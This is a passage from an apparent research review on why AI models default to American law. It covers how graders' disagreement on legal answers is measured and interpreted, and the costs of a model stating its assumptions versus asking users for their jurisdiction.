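Models learn which words tend to occur together. English web pages about income tax often mention the IRS, and Chinese pages about it mostly concern mainland China, so a model that predicts likely text will tend to assume the country most associated with the language. This would explain why Chinese companies' models use American rules in English. It also fits a finding in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) that models mostly write American English by default, and sometimes even when told to write another variety, although that finding concerns vocabulary and spelling rather than law.

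*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on training text. It trained small models from scratch on the same news articles, but only some of the models also saw each article's web address, country and continent. It then tested all the models on questions whose answers differed between two countries, and told them which country applied.

Mukherjee and colleagues counted how often a model's preference shifted to the right answer for both countries. The larger model trained with labels showing where each text came from did this for 24.1% of the pairs, compared with 21.4% for the larger model trained without them. For the smaller models, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. The labels helped the models keep countries apart, but only a little at these sizes. The comparison didn't vary how much text came from each country, so it doesn't show that a surplus of American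 text causes the American default.

Human feedback could add to the effect. After the first stage of training, developers teach a model to follow instructions, partly using answers that people write or rate. If most of these people are American, they may see nothing wrong with an answer that assumes American law. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after this stage and found that the American answer appeared more often afterwards.

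But the later versions also listed more answers per question, and this increase had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in US bias. Much of the rise in bias may come from models learning to give longer lists. The comparison also covers this whole training stage, not just the human ratings. And American raters are unlikely to explain why the Chinese companies' models use US rules in 81.1% of their single answers to English prompts, unless those models learned from text that American models had written.

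The company that runs a model may also add instructions or information that the user doesn't see. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the approximate location inferred from a user's IP address or a location saved in the chatbot's memory can influence search results. Wang and Suresh couldn't rule out hidden instructions for the four models they accessed through the developers' own services.

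However, they ran the other three models on their own computers, where no company could add hidden localisation, and found the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B used US rules in 49.4% of its English answers and 2.2% of its Chinese ones. Qwen3-8B used Chinese rules in 37.8% of its Chinese answers and none of its English ones. Hidden localisation therefore can't have produced the pattern in these models, though it may strengthen or weaken it in others. It could also make a consumer app behave differently from the model that researchers test. For example, someone in Berlin who asks ChatGPT about notice periods in English may get German rules because of their internet address, while a researcher who sends the same question directly to the model gets American ones.

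## Why graders disagree and what their disagreement shows

Human graders have default frameworks too, usually the law or religious school they trained in. When two of them mark the same answer differently, one may have made a mistake, or both may be right under different rules. Researchers usually report agreement between graders as a single number and treat high agreement as a sign that the marks are sound. On framework-dependent questions, however, agreement can be low even when every mark is correct, and high even when many are wrong.

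### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of answers to which two graders give the same mark. But two people who mark at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each handed out marks at random in the proportions they actually used. If both marked half the answers "right", they would both say "right" 25% of the time and both say "wrong" another 25%, so chance agreement would be 0.50.

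Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of graders, even if some of them skip items. *The SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus*, a collection of online news comments, uses it for that reason. Alpha has the same scale as kappa, and both are negative when graders agree less often than chance would predict. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) gives the usual rules of thumb: a kappa above 0.60 is substantial agreement, an alpha of 0.80 is reliable, and an alpha of 0.67 supports only tentative conclusions.

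### Two lawyers and no mistakes

Suppose a lawyer in Berlin and a lawyer in Sacramento mark the same 100 answers about contracts. Nobody has told them which law to use, so each correctly applies their own. They give different marks to 30 of the answers because the two laws differ.

| | Sacramento: right | Sacramento: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin: right | 35 | 15 |
| Berlin: wrong | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 70 answers, and each marks 50 as right, so

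kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Alpha is also 0.40. A test builder following the rules of thumb would suspect careless graders or faulty questions and might discard the marks, even though all 200 marks are correct.

The same 30 differences can produce a much lower kappa. Suppose both lawyers mark 65 answers as right and 5 as wrong, and split on the other 30 as before. Each now marks 80 as right, so chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.06. *LP-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models write legal propositions, avoids this "prevalence paradox" by using Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is less affected when most marks are the same. AC1 would be 0.56 here, but it still counts 30 pairs of correct marks as disagreements.

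A high agreement coefficient can also mislead. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated text that a model had extracted from court judgments, and nearly all their ratings were close to the top of the scale. On one scale, they gave identical ratings only 64.3% of the time, yet a version of Gwet's coefficient that gives partial credit for near misses was at least 0.93 on every scale.

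If a second lawyer from Berlin replaced the Sacramento lawyer, and all 100 answers were for users in California, both graders might apply German law. They would then agree on every answer and kappa would be 1, but 30 of each grader's marks would be wrong.

### Disagreement under one law

Lawyers who apply the same law also disagree, sometimes just as much. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether passages in court decisions applied an article of French law without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of 1,015 items, with a kappa of 0.33, close to the figures for Berlin and Sacramento. The researchers compare the pattern to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between the "core" of a legal concept, where its application is clear, and the "penumbra", where it is uncertain.

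Other figures for graders working under one law vary widely:

- Two Greek lawyers who marked answers for *GreekBarBench* (2025) had an alpha of 0.74.
- In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts rated from 1 to 5 how well descriptions of AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. Their alpha was 0.651. Three of them gave one credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5 on the same article.
- Three Swiss-trained experts who marked law exam answers for Fan and colleagues differed by about two points out of ten on average. Their marks had a correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of only 0.49. Correlation ignores a constant gap, so it stays high if one grader is always two points stricter.

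Lawyers marked students' work unevenly long before language models existed. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script using a model solution but no points scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between examiners marking Thai bar exam answers to a gap in the marking rules. Three examiners marked the same 15 essay answers using the same official regulation and model solution. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.36 overall, 0.75 for the ten answers to two of the questions, and −0.34 for the five answers to the remaining question.

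The answer to that question depended on an exception that protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section that contains the exception. One examiner considered their reasoning unusable and gave them 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The examiners agreed on Thai law and that the conclusion was right, but the regulation has no rule for marking a right conclusion that leaves out the decisive section. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the overall alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, but the published marks clearly show the disagreement over these three answers.

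### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Courts publish disagreements when judges dissent. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) collects votes from about 11,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Seven judges hear most contested cases, and 17 hear a few important ones.

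The judges split on about 7% of the 17,604 alleged violations. In about 60% of the split votes on seven-judge panels, only one judge dissented. The judges disagreed far less than the exam graders did, but they discuss a case before they vote, so their votes aren't independent.

The judges all apply the same Convention but come from 46 countries. Xu and colleagues list national legal training as one possible source of disagreement, along with flexible wording in the Convention and politically sensitive facts. They tested some of these sources by measuring how evenly the votes divided. Votes were slightly more even when the accused state was a strong democracy. They also report more division over vulnerable applicants, with a p-value of 0.006, but the t-statistic they give, −1.89, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, which makes the result weaker than it appears.

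They also trained a model to predict violations. It scored 69.3 on unanimous cases and 53.7 on split ones. On split cases, the probability it gave a violation differed from the share of judges who had found one by about 41 percentage points on average. If six of seven judges had found a violation (86%), an error of that size would put the model's estimate at 45%. Training the model on the vote shares reduced the average gap by only 0.3 points.

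How a split vote affects an answer key depends on the question. If the question is what the court decided, the majority's verdict is the only right answer. If the question was written before the judgment and is about whether the state had violated the Convention, a dissent is good evidence that the answer the majority rejected was defensible at the time.

### Sorting the disagreements

A test builder can find out why graders disagree, but only by recording more than their marks. The procedure needs at least two graders for each framework and has four steps:

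1. **Record the framework.** For every answer, each grader notes the law or school they applied, its date, the source they relied on and any fact they assumed.
2. **Measure agreement within and between frameworks.** Compare Berlin lawyers with each other, Sacramento lawyers with each other, and then the two groups.
3. **Fix the framework and mark the disputed answers again.** Graders who don't know the named law pass the answer to someone who does.
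4. **Adjudicate the disputes that remain.** Another expert reads the notes and sources and decides why the graders differ.

Suppose two lawyers from each city mark the 100 answers, and each of them slips on a random 5%. Two from the same city agree when both are right or both slip. Let w be their rate of agreement:

w = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

Two lawyers from different cities agree just as often on the 70 answers for which the laws give the same mark. On the other 30, they agree only if exactly one of them slips, which happens 9.5% of the time. Their overall rate of agreement, b, is

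b = 0.70 × 0.905 + 0.30 × 0.095 = 0.662

If d is the share of answers on which the two laws differ, then

d = (w − b) / (2w − 1) = 0.243 / 0.81 = 0.30

The builder can therefore estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the laws without knowing either law. The formula assumes only two possible marks, that both groups slip equally often, and that slips are independent. It is unreliable when w is near 0.5, because the denominator is close to 0. If b is about the same as w, different frameworks don't explain the disputes.

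The adjudicator's findings determine what happens to the answer key:

| Finding | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The graders agree once they apply the same law | Different frameworks | Write a key for each framework |
| Each has sound authority for an opposite conclusion | Unsettled law | Accept both answers |
| Each assumed a different fact | Ambiguous facts | Add the fact to the question |
| A grader withdraws the mark after reading the source | Error | Correct the mark |
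| They agree on the law and facts, but not on how to mark the answer | Gap in the rubric | Add a rule and mark every answer again |

The last row covers the Thai examiners. It is worth keeping separate from unsettled law because the builder can fix a gap in the rubric but can't settle a point of law.

Parts of this procedure have worked elsewhere. In *Deciphering disagreement*, law students labelled 200 provisions of EU legislation. The researchers then told them where they disagreed, but not what the others had chosen, and let them change their labels. For text that states an exception to a rule, alpha rose from 0.61 to 0.79, so many of the disagreements were probably slips. For the consequence in an if-then rule, alpha went from 0.59 to 0.57, so a second look didn't help. The students also labelled 20 provisions twice, apparently without noticing. Repeating items shows how often graders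 disagree with themselves, and a difference in frameworks can't cause that kind of disagreement.

An adjudicator also needs the option to leave a dispute open. In *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, four experts extracting emissions figures from company reports could mark an entry as unresolvable, but never needed to. Legal adjudicators would probably use that option more often, since rulings from two courts are more likely to leave a question open than a printed figure is.

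Graders also need a separate option for when they are unsure. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared models' labels for court opinions with those of three annotators. For most models, the most common mismatch was that the annotator chose a side and the model's label was "Unknown/Hard to Say". Adjudicators should count these cases separately from those in which two graders reached opposite conclusions.

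### One label or several

Most builders of legal datasets keep only the final label. In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2023) found that the builders of every dataset in the analysis had removed all traces of disagreement. The publications often gave little information about how the builders had arrived at the final labels, so readers couldn't judge how reliable the labels were. According to *Deciphering disagreement*, Braun examined 29 publications. Among those that reported alpha, the average was 0.677, barely above the threshold for tentative conclusions.

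There are good reasons to settle on one label. A test needs a rule for giving marks, and some disagreements are mistakes. If one grader in ten misreads a statute, recording the answer as "90% valid, 10% void" suggests doubt about a rule that nobody disputes. People who ask whether they must pay a bill also need an answer, and a court will eventually give one.

A single label, though, treats an unsettled question as settled. Dropping the disputed items doesn't solve this. *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, a paper on labels for emotion in text, points out that a system tested only on items people agree about will look more accurate than it is.

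Forcing graders to choose one label can also misrepresent their views. Suppose 100 lawyers consider whether a contract is valid. Forty think only "valid" is defensible, 20 think only "void" is, and 40 think both are. If 30 of the last 40 choose "void" when they have to pick, each label gets 50 votes, even though 80 of the lawyers accept "valid" and only 60 accept "void".

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend asking graders for every label they consider reasonable. They separate three sources of variation: real differences of interpretation, slips, and the effect of having to choose. If θ is the distribution of the sets of labels that graders would accept on careful reflection, the matrix E describes their slips, and F describes how they choose from a set, then the votes the researcher sees are

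O = F(Eθ)

Graders with different views can cast the same votes, which matters when builders choose an LLM judge by its agreement with people. In a test on toxic online comments, the judge that agreed best with single labels performed up to 34% worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues chose by allowing for several acceptable labels. The loss may be smaller in legal tests, because contract law is less a matter of taste than toxicity is.

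For framework-dependent questions, the distribution of marks partly reflects who did the grading, so keeping the whole distribution isn't enough. If three lawyers from Berlin mark the contract void and one from Sacramento doesn't, the resulting "75% void" doesn't measure how doubtful the contract is. A majority vote would be worse, because it would apply German law to Californians. Builders should therefore separate the marks by framework first, then keep every defensible answer within each framework.

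The instructions should specify whose law applies, so that all graders follow the same standard, and should ask graders for their own views on points that the law leaves open. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) calls the first kind of instruction prescriptive and the second descriptive. German examiners work under a similar rule. Nagl explains that they may not mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong, although they may give it fewer points than a better one.

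Publishing every grader's marks takes little work, and a builder who does so can still choose a final label. For *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), an arbiter with legal training resolved each disagreement, and the researchers published the arbiter's choices with all the original labels.

### Adding the missing context

Graders also disagree when they imagine different users. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested whether describing the user would make graders' judgments more consistent. They took 3,580 questions from five benchmarks for comparing models. Three language models all classified the same 1,881 questions as needing more context.

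The models then wrote follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might be "Do you have hypertension?", with the answer "yes". Malaviya and colleagues kept only the follow-ups that all three models marked as important, an average of about nine per question. They then chose one answer to each so that the answers together described one consistent user. People who checked a sample judged about 76% of the follow-ups important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

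Graders then compared pairs of replies and chose the better one or called a tie. The test had three versions. In the first, neither the models nor the graders had the context. In the second, only the graders had it. In the third, both did. Three people judged each of 100 examples per pair of models in each version, and five language models judged the full set.

The table shows how often graders preferred the first and second model in each pair, in percent. The rest were ties.

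| Models compared | Graders | No context | Graders only | Models and graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
| | Language models | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 | 68 / 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
| | Language models | 47 / 47 | 45 / 55 | 75 / 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |
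| | Language models | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 | 64 / 36 |

When both the models and the graders had context, human graders preferred GPT-4o to Gemini and Gemma to Jamba, the reverse of their choices without it. But the models had also written new replies for that version, so the change doesn't come from the grading alone. In the "graders only" column, which isolates the effect of grading, the language model graders reversed two of the three rankings and broke a near tie in the third, while the human graders changed none.

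Agreement, which Malaviya and colleagues measured as the share of graders who sided with the majority, also rose. When only the graders had the context, it went from 66–71% to 71–75% for people, depending on the pair of models compared, and from 64–73% to 75–81% for language models. The gains were statistically significant for language models, but for people only one was, in the version where the models writing the answers had the context too. Graders cited style and other surface features less often as the reason for their choice.

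Even with context, people's agreement was not far above chance. The measure doesn't correct for chance, so three people who each tossed a coin to choose between the two replies would score 75% on average. If they chose at random among the two replies and a tie, they would score 63%. Agreement was higher, at 77–83%, when the two replies differed in how many of the follow-up requirements they met, so context seems to help most when it gives graders something definite to check.

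The researchers also had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's context-free replies were to different kinds of users. It rated them more relevant to people from Western cultures, those with middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults than to others. As a check, people rated 25 replies for each of the three attributes. Their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is doubtful.

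Few of these questions were about law, but the method suits country better than most kinds of context, because "Where do you live?" has a short list of possible answers and the answer often determines which rules the grader should apply. Two 2026 studies described earlier, *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* and *Rational Clarification*, also grade a reply against one stated interpretation, but neither measures whether this makes graders agree more.

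### When the judge assumes a country

An LLM judge is trained on much the same text as the models it marks, so it may default to the same country's law. Suppose 100 questions come from users in Germany, but the judge applies Californian law without disclosing it, and this changes the correct answer to 30 of them. The judge would then give 70% to a model that answers every question correctly under German law and 100% to one that answers every question correctly under Californian law, although only 70 of the second model's answers are right for these users. The judge's perfect agreement with the second model could also be mistaken for evidence that the judge is reliable.

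The evidence that judges do this is mostly indirect. The previous section showed that models infer a country from the language of the question and answer accordingly, and nothing suggests that they stop when grading. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* cites work by Bignotti and Camassa in which GPT-4 tended to favour particular interpretations of a constitution in complex cases, instead of reflecting the range of legal positions. The close agreement between FiqhQA's judge and its human graders isn't evidence either way, because the questions named the school.

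The Thai study is clearer evidence that judges can share a preference. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 language models mark the same essays that the three examiners had marked. On the disputed answers, 22 of the models gave average marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none matched the strict one. Three models that the researchers studied more closely had an alpha of 0.77 among themselves, about twice that of the examiners. The models had merely left out a reading that a qualified examiner held, but a builder who saw only the two alphas might conclude that the models were the better graders.

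Some of the models may have been compromising rather than siding with the majority. For one disputed answer, the examiners had chosen either "unusable" or "good", and the three closely studied models gave 5.5 or 6 points, which the regulation calls "acceptable". The dispute was also about a marking rule, not which country's law applied.

A direct test would give a grader the same replies with and without the name of the country, in two languages, and count how many marks changed. None of these studies does that for legal answers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

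### Keeping the judge to the right rules

The easiest precaution is to name the framework in the judge's instructions. The instructions should also say when the question doesn't indicate a country. Ceron and colleagues told their judge to treat the country as unknown unless the question contained a cue such as a US state or an American tax form. Naming the country may not be enough, since models sometimes give the American answer even when the question names another country.

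Graders who are given the relevant law have less need to rely on memory. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers without specialist legal training marked GPT-4o's answers using an agency's official answer and the relevant legal documents. Their kappa was 0.88, higher than most of the figures for lawyers above. An LLM judge agreed with the human marks on 88.3% of the answers. Nearly all the disagreements came from the judge being too strict. It rejected 10.8% of all answers when the humans had accepted them, and accepted only 0.9% that the humans had rejected. It sometimes failed answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official one. Graders also need the version of the law in force on the date of the question, or they will all agree on an outdated rule.

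A rubric written for the question and jurisdiction also helps. Nagl reports that a grading scheme reduced the spread between people marking a German mock exam from 5.25 to 2.94 points. Giving GPT-5 both a sample solution and a grading scheme raised its agreement with human graders on German exams (weighted kappa) from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so builders need to test a rubric with the judge they plan to use.

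Breaking a long answer into separate statements also helps graders agree. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts who marked one statement at a time agreed 11% more on whether answers were correct. They agreed no better on relevance, which depends more on what the grader thinks the user needs.

A rubric that lists only one line of argument can lead a grader to fail a defensible answer that takes another, and Nagl found no study that had tested automatic graders of legal answers on such alternatives. Even with a rubric, an automatic grader can miss an error that matters more than the rest of the answer. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, an automatic grader with the official criteria and solution gave three model-written court judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The examination committee had given them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

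That leaves a check by experts who know the local rules. HealthBench's physicians came from many countries, but a rubric about German tenancy law needs an expert in that law. These experts should mark a sample from each jurisdiction before they see the judge's marks because, as Nagl notes, graders tend to move their marks towards one they have already seen.

The builder should then report the judge's agreement with the experts separately for each jurisdiction. In a test of 100 answers, 90 might concern American law and ten other countries' laws. A judge that agrees with the experts on 86 of the American answers and four of the others agrees with them 90% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time on the answers that matter to users outside the United States.

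## Whether models should state their assumptions or ask

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot, "How long can my landlord keep my deposit?" and mentions no place. The model can respond in five ways:

- answer silently: "21 days."
- answer with a stated assumption: "In California, 21 days."
- answer for several frameworks: "In California, 21 days. In New York, 14. In Texas, 30."
- ask first: "Which state is the flat in?"
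- abstain: "I can't advise on that. A tenants' association could help."

It can also mix them, for example by giving the Californian deadline and then asking where the flat is.

### What each choice costs

The best choice depends on how likely the model's guess is to be right and how much harm a wrong guess does. A rough calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. Let p be the probability that the framework the model assumes is the user's own, and let 1 be the cost to the user of answering one short question. Suppose that

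- an error the user never notices costs 10
- a mismatch the user does notice costs 1, because they have to write back with the right place
- a stated assumption costs 0.1, for the extra words
- users notice a stated mismatch 70% of the time

If silent errors always go unnoticed, and the model knows the law of every place, the expected costs are

silent = 10 × (1 − p)

stated = 0.1 + (1 − p) × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10) = 0.1 + 3.7 × (1 − p)

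asking = 1

| p | Silent | Stated | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.12 | 8.80 | 3.36 | 1.00 |

The last row roughly matches the tenant's case if the model is told only that the flat is in the United States and assumes it is in California, where about 12% of Americans live.

Stating an assumption and asking have the same expected loss when 0.1 + 3.7 × (1 − p) = 1, so p is about 0.76. Below that, the model should ask. Silence has a lower expected loss than stating the assumption only when p is above 0.984. The formula slightly overstates the loss from silence, since a British reader who sees a reference to the IRS may realise that the answer is American. But even if users caught a fifth of silent errors, the expected loss from silence at p = 0.8 would be 1.64, nearly twice that of stating the assumption.

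An answer that covers several frameworks takes longer to read. Say each entry adds a penalty of 0.2. For the phone-call question, where 60% of users live in country A, the correct three-way answer has a penalty of 0.6, compared with 1 for asking and 0.1 + 0.4 × 3.7 = 1.58 for "In A, yes". The list therefore has the lowest penalty, provided that people read the right entry. Adding a country to the list lowers the total penalty if its share of users times 3.7 is more than 0.2, so its share must be above about 5%. A list of all fifty American states would have a penalty of 10, so for the deposit question the model should ask which state applies.

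Abstaining makes little sense when only the place is missing, because one question would supply it. It can be the best choice when the model lacks the legal knowledge to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for asking a question, 10 for a wrong answer, and 4 for abstaining, which leaves the user to find help elsewhere. If the model would still be wrong with probability e after learning the place, asking has an expected penalty of 1 + 10e, so abstaining is better when e is above 0.3. The "I don't know" replies to questions about Islamic law fit this second case, because those questions already named the school.

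### Numbers nobody has measured

All of these costs are assumptions, and so is the 70%. Some matter more than others. In general, if asking costs c, stating costs t, a noticed mismatch costs m, an unnoticed error costs L and users notice a stated mismatch with probability n, the break-even point is

p* = 1 − (c − t) / (n × m + (1 − n) × L)

If users notice only half of mismatches, p* rises from 0.76 to 0.84. If they notice 90%, it falls to 0.53. The harm of an error matters even more. With L = 100, which might suit a missed deadline for appealing an eviction, p* is 0.97, so the model should nearly always ask. With L = 2, p* is 0.31.

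Developers could estimate p from records of where their users live, but outside researchers mostly can't. An average over all users would also be a poor guide to a particular message. A tenant who writes "flat" and "£900" is probably in Britain, though England and Scotland have different tenancy laws. Someone who asks about the funeral prayer in Indonesian very likely follows the Shafi'i school, so the model can simply state that assumption, but the user's school is hard to infer when the same question is in English.

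The notice rate n is the hardest to guess because it depends on how the model words the assumption and how carefully people read. An experiment could measure it by giving people answers for the wrong state and counting how many object. The closest evidence comes from research on clarifying questions.

### Noticing that something is missing

A model can't ask for the country, or state which one it has assumed, unless it detects that the country is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains why this is harder than spotting an ambiguous question. "Who's on the roster of the Giants?" has several readings, all visible in the wording, whereas the deposit question has one clear reading but leaves out the country. Users seldom know that the model needs this information, and the model can assume a country without saying so and answer confidently.

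Older models did fill gaps in this way. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, paired 2,123 vague English sentences with more specific versions, such as "Don't spend too much" and "Don't spend too much cash". They tested whether models assigned a higher probability to text that correctly labelled one sentence as underspecified and the other as more specific than to text with the labels swapped. The best model, Mistral 7B, did so 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But when the vagueness wasn't pointed out, the models interpreted the vague sentences much like the specific ones, with little sign of uncertainty.

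*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) also reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. This fits the finding in *Wrong with Confidence* that a model mentioned the missing detail, or its own assumption about it, in fewer than 6% of answers.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals, to detect questions that lack the information needed to answer them. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen unanswerable question as more likely to be unanswerable than a randomly chosen answerable one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained on one set of maths problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on others, and probes for questions about a text passage scored 0.77 to 0.90.

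Kamiński and colleagues then used a probe as a gate. Whenever the probe fired, the model asked a question and a simulated user replied. The gate did almost as well as one given the correct labels. Yet across four models, it didn't reliably produce better final answers than letting the model respond as usual. They conclude that most of the remaining problem lies in how models use the clarification.

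The comparison set the penalty for asking at exactly 1 because it assumed that the model would answer correctly once the user had replied. Maths problems may be a harsh test of that assumption, since a reply like "Texas" is easier to use than a missing quantity in the middle of a calculation. But a model may still answer for its default country after the user names another.

### Training models to ask

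Ordinary training may discourage models from asking clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this happens because raters see only the conversation so far when they compare two possible next messages. If a user asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit, "Which state is the flat in?" contains no answer, so it tends to lose to "21 days", particularly if the rater lives in California, where that is the deadline.

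One training method rates possible replies by simulating the next turns with users who mean different things by the same question, then prefers the reply that leads to the right answers at the end. Models trained this way scored 5% higher on F1, measured against the answers to all the meanings, than models trained on ordinary ratings. The questions were general factual ones, but the same method could simulate a tenant in each of several states.

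*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained models by rewarding them for how a simulated conversation turned out, not just for the next reply. In a study with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%. This is evidence that questions don't always waste time, though the people were writing documents with the model's help, and someone who wants one number may be less patient.

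The quality of the question matters too. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), users compared clarifying questions from a coding assistant built to ask them with questions from a baseline. They preferred the assistant's questions in 68% of cases for precision and focus, and in 53% for being easy to act on. The study compared only questions, so it doesn't show whether programmers would have preferred an answer with a stated assumption.

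### Satisfied users check less

Asking clarifying questions can make people less likely to catch a model's mistakes, an effect that satisfaction scores don't measure. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make six everyday decisions with a chatbot that either asked clarifying questions or didn't. Some of its recommendations broke a requirement the person had explicitly stated. People who were asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones.

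They were especially likely to miss an error in the part of the decision that the question had addressed. Something similar could happen with legal advice. A tenant who has just told the model "Texas" has good reason to believe that the answer is based on Texas law, and may not check whether it accounts for the lease they described.

The cost comparison can include this. Suppose a tenth of answers are still wrong after the user supplies the place, and users miss half of those errors. Asking then costs

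1 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.55

A user who notices that the stated assumption doesn't match their case and writes back faces the same risk, so a noticed mismatch also carries a penalty of 1.55. The break-even point falls from 0.76 to about 0.65, which makes stating an assumption the better choice over a wider range. The model can reduce the risk by naming the place again in its answer, as in "In Texas, 30 days." It should state the framework even after asking the user which one applies.

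It is unknown whether people pay more attention to a stated assumption than to an answer that follows a question. *Is That Clear?* compared conversations with and without questions, but it did not test a plain answer that stated its assumption.

### What a lawyer would put in the answer

Lawyers who advise the public usually begin by finding out where the client lives and what has happened. In workshops built around realistic cases, Cheong, Xia and colleagues asked 20 legal experts how chatbots should handle requests for legal advice (*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But...*, 2024). The experts mostly wanted models to help people work out the right questions and find the relevant information, not to give definitive legal judgments. They also raised problems that an accuracy score doesn't measure, including confidentiality, liability for bad advice, and laws that let only licensed lawyers practise.

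This advice favours asking questions and stating assumptions over leaving assumptions unstated, but a model can take "find the relevant information" too far. A tenant who asks about a deposit deadline needs a number from a statute, and four paragraphs on how to find a lawyer would serve them poorly. The experts' caution makes more sense for a question like "Will I win?", where the answer depends on evidence the chatbot hasn't seen.

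A good answer to the tenant could be short. It would give the deadline, name the state, cite the provision so the tenant can quote it to the landlord, and mention any fact that would change the result, such as whether the tenant has given the landlord a new address.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI (2025) told its models to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user" in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how they should behave. Models should first look for the missing information in context or through a web search. If a question would be trivial, they should state an assumption that the user can correct. They should attempt an answer and mention what information would improve it, unless a wrong guess would do too much harm or the task is too unclear. This was a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the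 document, which context alone can override.

In one of OpenAI's examples the model should state its assumption, and in another it should ask. When a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant a different Rochester. Asking "New York or Minnesota?" first counts as a violation. When a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, the model should ask which of three teams they mean, unless its memory of earlier chats shows which one they support. Assuming they mean the San Francisco baseball team without such a clue is a violation.

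The comparison of losses roughly agrees with both. A wrong list of colleges does little harm, and with L = 2, stating an assumption is better than asking whenever p is above 0.31. For Rochester, New York, p should be well above that because it is the much larger city. With three teams called the Giants, p could be close to 0.31.

The rejected reply about the Giants names the team, much as "In California, 21 days" names the state, but it gives no sign that the model was guessing. The Rochester reply does so by mentioning other Rochesters. A tenant in Texas who reads "In California, 21 days" can spot the mismatch, but adding "Is your flat somewhere else?" makes it harder to miss.

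OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If a tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a security deposit, an unqualified "21 days" is a confident right answer in Los Angeles but a confident wrong one in Houston. Without the tenant's location, a model can't determine which it has given.

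In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to what people intend. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on using conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what a person wants. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), models should cover all the possibilities in an ambiguous question if they can, and ask for clarification as needed. That would favour the three-way answer to the phone-call question. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in practice.

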